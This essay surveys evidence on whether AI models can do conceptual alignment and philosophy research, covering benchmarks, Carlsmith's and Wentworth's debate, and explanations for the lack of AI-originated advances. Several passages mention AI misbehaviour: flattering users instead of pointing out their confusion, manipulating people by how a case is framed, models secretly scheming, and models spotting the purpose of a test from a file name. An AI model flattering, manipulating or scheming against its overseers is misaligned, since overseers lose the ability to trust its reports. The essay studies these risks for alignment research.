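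The remaining 20% measures consistency. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives a 40% probability to "some AI systems are conscious" but 50% to "some AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights", because the second claim can't be more likely than the first. The index uses 567 such checks, which the researchers selected from nearly 14,000 written by models. A model that fails many of them is unreliable on the subject, but a model could pass them all by reasoning consistently from a mistaken theory.

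The highest possible score on the index is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the index with a score of 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the limit of the argument test in about a year. So models are improving at recognising good arguments, which matters for Leike's plan to have AI assistants help people evaluate research. The index does not yet measure whether models can produce good arguments. The researchers have a method for testing this: one model writes a new criticism, and another grades it after seeing how experts rated earlier ones.

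### Surveys and imitation

Other tests compare models with philosophers directly. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. In January 2025, Satron gave the survey's core questions to five models and asked how they would answer if they had opinions (*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*). One model answered that truth means matching the facts, and that it would divert a runaway trolley to reduce the number of deaths. The philosopher David Freeborn also gave the survey to various models, as Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes.

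These answers show which views a model leans toward, as do answers to DTBench's attitude questions. A model might agree with most philosophers because it has learned what they usually say, or disagree because it is confused or has noticed something they missed.

In a blind comparison, experts tried to distinguish the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing from text by GPT-3, a 2020 model. They did better than chance but less well than expected, according to the review *From Text to Discovery* (2026), which cites the result as a sign of how convincingly models can replicate philosophical reasoning. The result is better evidence that models can imitate a philosopher, because GPT-3 was copying reasoning that Dennett had already done.

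### How much philosophy alignment needs

Good test scores matter more if alignment depends on AI doing philosophy well. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that it does, though less than people often assume. Philosophers work out how familiar concepts, such as knowledge or honesty, apply to strange cases, and AI systems will have to do the same in situations unlike their training. Carlsmith calls this skill "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, but people may still care that an AI extends it in a way they would endorse.

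He doesn't think developers need to settle consciousness, metaethics or decision theory in advance. He also doesn't think they need an AI whose values they would trust to run the universe, or concepts so exact that they survive unlimited optimisation. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to know that people don't want it to kill them or lie about its motives. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time, usually without permanent harm.

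His main exception is manipulation. Suppose a very capable AI wants to know whether some way of influencing a person is acceptable. It could ask the person, but it may be able to predict that they will say yes to one description of the case and no to another. Choosing a description is then also a way of influencing the person, so it raises the same question. Mistakes about manipulation could be catastrophic, and AI systems might make them while people were relying on those systems for alignment research.

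Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be able to do human-like philosophy by default. He thinks the harder problem is disposition, or getting an AI to reason this way when it could reason differently. Ethics may be especially difficult because evidence never settles ethical disputes the way it eventually settles forecasts. He grants that it matters when AI gains the ability, since people want help with alignment before superintelligence arrives.

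One reader replied that Carlsmith had understated the difficulty, partly because nobody has a good explicit account of what philosophy is. This reader feared that AI systems would surpass people at most things while remaining bad at philosophy. By then it might be too late to stop, unless the systems recognised their own weakness. Another thought that a world where superintelligent manipulation was a real problem would already be absurdly dangerous, and wondered whether Carlsmith would prefer a pause. A third pointed out that human worldviews have included the Aztecs', so "human-like" may rule out very little.

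The first objection is the most serious, because "eventually" is no help during the years when people would rely on AI for alignment research. The steady rise in the index makes a long lag in ability look less likely, at least for judging arguments. The tests provide much less evidence about disposition. A model that rates arguments well in an exam might still use bad ones when trying to persuade somebody, and the shift in Kimi's answers shows that training a model for one purpose can change how it reasons about another.

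### Questions without an answer key

If a model had invented functional decision theory before Yudkowsky and Soares did, DTBench could not have included a question about it. A consistency check might have found contradictions in the theory, and experts could have rated the objections to it. But causal decision theorists would still have rejected its advice to take one box in Newcomb's problem, for the same reasons as in 1969, and no score could have shown whether they were right. The theory could have counted as AI-originated progress if specialists had taken it up.

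The same gap underlies Wei Dai's worry that nobody could confirm an AI had learned to reason well instead of merely to persuade. Carlsmith suggests examining how a model reasons as well as what it concludes. Researchers could give a model time to reflect on its principles and study how its views change, or use transparency tools to see whether it reasons in ways they trust. They would still need to decide which ways of reasoning to trust, and philosophers disagree about that too.

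## Competing explanations of the gap

By October 2026, language models had proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, and they were getting better at judging philosophical arguments. But nobody could point to a conceptual advance in alignment that had clearly come from a model. Conceptual alignment work may be too hard to check, or models may lack the ability to do it. Perhaps hardly anyone has seriously tried, or the field has always moved slowly and it is too early to expect results. The advances may also exist but not have been recognised.

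### Checking

According to this explanation, models became good at mathematics because a computer could check their work, both during training and when developers picked the best of many attempts. There is no comparable automatic check for conceptual work such as a new account of what a goal is.

Carlsmith accepted much of this in his 2025 essay but proposed a workaround. Developers would first automate the alignment research that experiments can check, then use the extra labour to find out how far they can trust AI with the rest. Some agents would run experiments comparing methods of scalable oversight. Others would examine the inner workings of the AI that produced the research, or test how its training carries over to new tasks. For example, if people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, researchers could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which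 would give them some evidence about level 3.

Carlsmith expected safe superintelligence to require more conceptual work, but he was cautiously optimistic that developers could build an alignment MVP without major untestable conceptual advances. If he is right, AI's poor conceptual record so far is not a great setback, because conceptual work was supposed to come after the MVP.

One reader doubted that the physics method would work for alignment research. A model that had only learned to impress people would do well at levels 1 and 2, where people can usually tell good research from bad, but it would fail at level 3 without anyone noticing.

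Wentworth objected that Carlsmith had underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking. When Wentworth looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, he found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would probably produce the same two figures. Wentworth thought one group had unknowingly measured something else, apparently how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replied that his definition concerns how people evaluate a claim, and that biologists could probably test this explanation if an AI suggested it.

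Wentworth answered that such checks work in only one direction. He often wants to know whether a paper is missing a key idea. If an AI names one, he can usually confirm that the paper needs it, but he has no way to check an answer that nothing is missing. He already had this trouble with models, which sometimes flattered him instead of pointing out his confusion.

Carlsmith pointed out that AI developers are in much the same position. They can't verify that a model has suggested every good change to a neural network's design, yet they benefit from the changes it does suggest. Wentworth roughly agreed, and concluded that if heavy training doesn't make AI good at conceptual work, it will also leave AI rather bad at ordinary science. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' trial fit this conclusion.

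How much a missed idea matters depends on what the AI is used for. A theorist looking for a new definition can still benefit from a model that finds one and overlooks 99 others. But if a company releases a powerful system because its AI found no hole in the safety argument, a hole it missed could have serious consequences. Wentworth's objection is therefore a better reason not to trust AI with safety judgements than to expect no conceptual progress from it.

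Bowkis and colleagues address the company's situation. They describe a process in which each generation of AI helps people estimate how likely the next one is to be secretly working against them. They expect AI errors in this work to be harder to catch than human ones, partly because of the selection for approval that had worried Leike's critics in 2022, and partly because AI errors may be unlike any that a colleague would make. For example, an agent testing whether a model is scheming might name the file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model.

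Several pieces of research can also share an error, as Pfau warned. Suppose ten papers each offer evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight don't handle shared errors well. One reader told them that their model of research seemed too simple, partly because it left out lucky discoveries and ideas from outside. Either might expose a shared assumption, but researchers can't count on that happening.

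Most theorists have reported noticing the faults in AI-written conceptual work quickly, as Wentworth did. If undetected errors were the main problem, they should have accepted much of this work and regretted it later. Their reports suggest that the lack of a reliable way to grade conceptual work has so far done more harm in training models than in selecting among their outputs. Models may be bad at this work because nobody could teach it to them, even though experienced readers can still tell that the results are bad.

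Some evidence also suggests that having a good way to score attempts is not enough for AI to speed up research. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, looks for changes in the rate of public discoveries. By August 2026, reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply and mathematical results had probably sped up, but optimization showed no clear acceleration, even though a program can score most of the attempts. In a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the overall progress. The chess program Stockfish was still improving at about its usual rate. Cunningham and Rush found the lack of clear acceleration in optimization puzzling, and noted that AI companies may be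 keeping some of their discoveries secret.

If the main obstacle is checking the work, AI should keep contributing to alignment mostly where results can be proved or scored, as in the work where Anthropic's agents reduced common alignment failures. AI should start contributing to conceptual work soon after somebody finds a way of grading it that experts trust.

### Ability

Models might be unable to form new concepts, however well people could grade their work. In February 2025 Wyeth claimed that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. Demski doubted this and asked for counterexamples. He had heard a rumour that a model had explained why one step of a chemist's synthesis was failing and suggested a fix that worked, and that the chemist could not find the idea published anywhere. He also cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned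 a model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities, after which the model could identify the city as Paris. Models can evidently draw conclusions that are not stated in their training data, though in this case the researchers already knew the answer.

Readers suggested several cases, and others disputed them:

- Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a model to write millions of programs. A few of them constructed a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. One reader objected that the model was only a component of a larger search system.
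- An AI "co-scientist" proposed five hypotheses, one of which matched a research team's unpublished finding. But the team had reportedly published a related result and given it to the system.
- In a paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, models suggested an interesting conjecture and found a more elegant proof than the authors had. But the authors had selected that proof from many bad ones, and may have proved the result first.

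One participant used the last case to question how people assign credit. Mathematicians often think of five half-formed ideas, reject four, and notice something interesting while the fifth is failing. The participant argued that if a model supplies the ideas and a person does the rejecting, they have had the insight together. Anyone who credits only the person will see no AI insights until models can do everything alone, and will then be surprised. A strict test for AI-originated progress also misses these shared insights.

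Wyeth said that proving an open conjecture would meet his standard, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for that purpose. Models have since done this many times, so his 2025 claim is out of date by that test. But he also described the standard as "conceptual knowledge production", and the debate is now about whether models can do that.

After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Thane Ruthenis, who also writes on LessWrong, argued that all AI-generated mathematics still appeared "conceptually stale". He said models had combined known pieces in known ways, with enormous labour, into constructions that taught people little. His best argument is that new concepts can be small, so models that were getting better at all kinds of mathematics should have produced a minor one long before a result as large as Navier–Stokes. He suspected that training on checkable tasks makes models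 better at those tasks but not at others. He granted that a model with unlimited computing power might still find new concepts, but so would a random generator of proofs, and the computing power required might be impractically large.

A commenter suggested recognising a new concept by how long it takes experts to understand it. Great work by the best mathematicians takes other experts days or even months to understand, because they have to learn a new way to think. The commenter believed that experts with the right background could follow AI proofs immediately, unless the explanation was bad or missing.

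The latest AI proofs only partly support Ruthenis. Yuen and Sauer both thought the ones they read used known techniques. But Ruthenis described the results as counterexamples and similar constructions, which doesn't fit the two strongest cases. Yuen's problem about entangled players required a proof about every game of a certain kind, and the zeta paper proves something about every nontrivial zero. If number theorists start using that paper's new sieve on other problems, the strictest version of the ability explanation will be wrong.

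Ruthenis's claim about training is also uncertain. One reader pointed out that successive Claude models had become better at a Pokémon video game, apparently without training on it. Ruthenis answered that the game, unlike research, is divided into small tasks and keeps players on course. Another reader saw little difference between incremental and conceptual discoveries, since enough small steps might add up to a new concept. The rising scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index are slight evidence against Ruthenis, though judging an argument may be much easier than inventing one.

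If models lack the ability, more money and more patient experts should make little difference, and models should be similarly disappointing in every field that needs new concepts. Ruthenis thought people who attempted original work with models had already found this. But one researcher replied that they had never really tried to use models as research partners, so perhaps he shouldn't count them as evidence.

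### Effort

Yudhister Kumar argued on LessWrong in May 2026 that a lack of effort explained the gap. He expected that by early 2027 a model could settle almost any well-specified mathematical question as efficiently as nearly any expert. He also thought AI was improving faster at mathematics than at AI research, so he expected a period when mathematical guarantees would be easy to obtain but AI would not yet have automated its own development. He thought theorists could use that period to make progress on safety, but he saw almost nobody preparing for it.

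Kumar knew of basically no one building tools that could turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics useful for safety. He knew of nobody building AI tools for purely conceptual subjects such as metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. He listed a few organisations doing related work and quoted a model's estimate that they had received $105–145 million in total, $79 million of it from a single programme.

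Cunningham and Rush list spending as one possible reason for the difference between fields. Software security is an example of what a larger effort might do. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would donate up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and other companies have similar programmes. According to METR, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of those 39. Mathematics has also had far more attention than alignment theory. OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems, while Lorell spent roughly a month getting models to prove one conjecture.

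Several people who replied to Kumar said that the field was short of questions, not computing power. One argued that turning a scientific or philosophical problem into a precise mathematical one is usually most of the work, and that nobody knows how to do it systematically. This commenter knew of almost no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with advanced AI. Another thought that AI might become superhuman at proofs without being able to come up with good concepts, and that alignment needed insight more than guarantees. A third, whose group had considered AI philosophy, also thought the bottleneck came before formalization. That group favoured having people work closely with models, as proponents of cyborgism had suggested.

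Kumar replied that quick answers to precise questions can help people find the right concepts. Complexity theorists, for example, have reached a rough consensus about many unproved assumptions by combining partial proofs with intuition. A game theorist with a powerful model could almost immediately test what a new definition implies. The history of total trust supports him, since Dorst's co-authors used a computer to find the counterexample that ruled out a narrower rule. But people had proposed both rules, so a faster search would have saved them time without supplying the idea.

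Kumar's description of the spending is probably about right, so the failures so far are weak evidence about what models could do. It is less clear that money alone would help. Companies can spend $100 million looking for vulnerabilities because they can tell when they have found one, while a funder of conceptual research would need another way to decide whether to continue. Resolution, where Pfau works, may offer an early test. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to invest heavily in automating research guided by theory. If lack of effort is the main obstacle, spending of this kind should start to produce conceptual advances.

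### Base rates

People were slow at this work too. Suppose that recognised advances in conceptual alignment research arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The probability of seeing none in *t* years is

*P*(none) = *e*^(−*rt*)

If people working without AI made one advance every two years, *r* would be 0.5. Wentworth said the models became really useful to his work around the spring of 2026, so six months is a reasonable period to consider. The table shows the probability that the field would make no advance in that time, for different speedups from AI.

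| Speed-up from AI | Advances per year | Chance of none in six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 78% |
| Twice as fast | 1 | 61% |
| Ten times as fast | 5 | 8% |
| A hundred times as fast | 50 | About 1 in 70 billion |

On these assumptions, six months without an advance is good evidence against the hundredfold increase Leike hoped for, and fairly good evidence against a tenfold one. It is almost no evidence about whether AI has doubled the rate. If it had, the chance of seeing no advance would fall below 5% only after about three years.

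Small numbers of results are hard to interpret even in mathematics. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and METR counts 13 solutions dated between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, mathematicians and AI had solved two more problems and half of another, with AI contributing to one of the two and to the half. Even if the half counts as a whole solution, the old pace would produce at least three solutions in that time about 11% of the time. The evidence that mathematics sped up became much stronger once OpenAI released hundreds of results.

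Mathematics also had thousands of precise problems ready to try. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of those it attempted, by the company's count. If agent foundations had ten equally precise questions and models succeeded at the same rate, the chance of no successes would be 0.94¹⁰, or 54%. A model could therefore solve none of the problems in a field with few precise questions, even if it were as good at them as at mathematics problems.

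This explanation's rate of one advance every two years is only an illustration, because nobody has a list like Green's for conceptual alignment research. Advances may also arrive in clusters, because one good definition makes others easier to find. Most importantly, specialists need time to adopt an idea. If they usually take more than six months, even a tenfold increase since the spring would not be visible yet. If low base rates are the main explanation, human theorists working without AI should have made equally few advances in the same period, and some advances that originated with AI should appear over the next few years.

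### Recognition

The millions of words that models have written about alignment may already contain some advances that specialists have missed or cannot agree are advances. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) warned that experts could struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI.

A comment on Carlsmith's essay argues that this could be worse in conceptual work. In the sciences, people with good judgement often work out the answer from indirect evidence, then gather more direct evidence until the doubters are convinced, as geologists did with plate tectonics. Philosophers usually have no such evidence to gather, so bad ideas survive and the people who hold them can hire others like themselves. A good AI-written theory of agency might convince only the few readers with the best judgement, and they would have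 no way to show everyone else that they were right.

The amount of text makes the problem worse. METR found that monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Cunningham and Rush warn against treating these figures as a count of discoveries. If the volume of writing on alignment theory grows in the same way, readers will have to ignore most of it, and a filter like the one Wyeth wanted for AI-assisted posts would hide good ideas along with the slop that Christiano fears.

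However, specialists have recognised good work quickly when it was clear, as with the counterexamples from Pochuev and Claude. Both were mathematical, but theorists can also take up a definition, as Demski did with logical induction. Cooper and colleagues' raters agreed closely even about philosophical criticisms after discussing them. Specialists are therefore unlikely to miss every good AI idea they read carefully, and it is more likely that they have not read most of them.

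The explanation is also too easy to defend, because a lack of known advances is exactly what one would expect if nobody could recognise them. It needs positive evidence, such as a definition that the field adopts from a human theorist in 2028 and that somebody then finds in a model's transcript from 2026. A few discoveries like that would show that advances had gone unnoticed. The chats that Demski published would be a good place to look.

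### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true together, and the difficulty of checking conceptual work could cause three of the others. Developers who can't grade this work can't train models to do it well, funders who can't see results have little reason to pay for more, and readers without an agreed standard will overlook good ideas. Low base rates are compatible with each of these explanations.

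The stricter versions of these explanations do conflict. If models can't form new concepts at all, they haven't produced any that people failed to recognise, and spending more on the same models won't help. The table lists some ways to tell the explanations apart.

| Test | One possible result | Another possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents a large budget and the questions behind unpublished agent foundations papers, then ask the authors to judge the agents' definitions | The authors use some of the definitions, so a lack of effort explains much of the gap | The authors reject them all, so effort alone is not enough |
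| Train a model on experts' ratings of conceptual arguments, then ask it for new arguments | The new arguments are much better, so the lack of a grade was holding models back | The model rates arguments well but still writes bad ones, which suggests a lack of ability |
| Have theorists judge human and AI ideas without knowing which is which, then see which ideas the field uses three years later | The field uses AI ideas that the theorists had dismissed, so recognition is a serious problem | It uses almost none of them, so there was probably little to recognise |
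| Count the AI-originated advances that specialists adopt by late 2029 | A few appear, so 2026 was probably too early to judge | None appear, so low base rates become a poor excuse |

A reader of Ruthenis's post proposed a more direct test of ability. Researchers would train a large model on data that never mentioned some deep subject, such as general relativity, then give it one textbook on the subject and ask it to do research at the level of a competent graduate student. The reader predicted that the model would manage routine calculations but fail to find the right way to set up a problem, which students regularly learn to do. A success would be strong evidence against Ruthenis. The test would be expensive because developers would have to train a model specially and remove every trace of the subject from its data.

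Bowkis and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment to test how well reviewers find errors. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. Because the first team would know where the errors were, they could count how many the reviewers missed and see which review methods worked best. In conceptual research, though, the planted errors would have to be ones that everyone agreed were errors, so the experiment would leave out the mistakes theorists worry about most, which nobody yet knows how to recognize.
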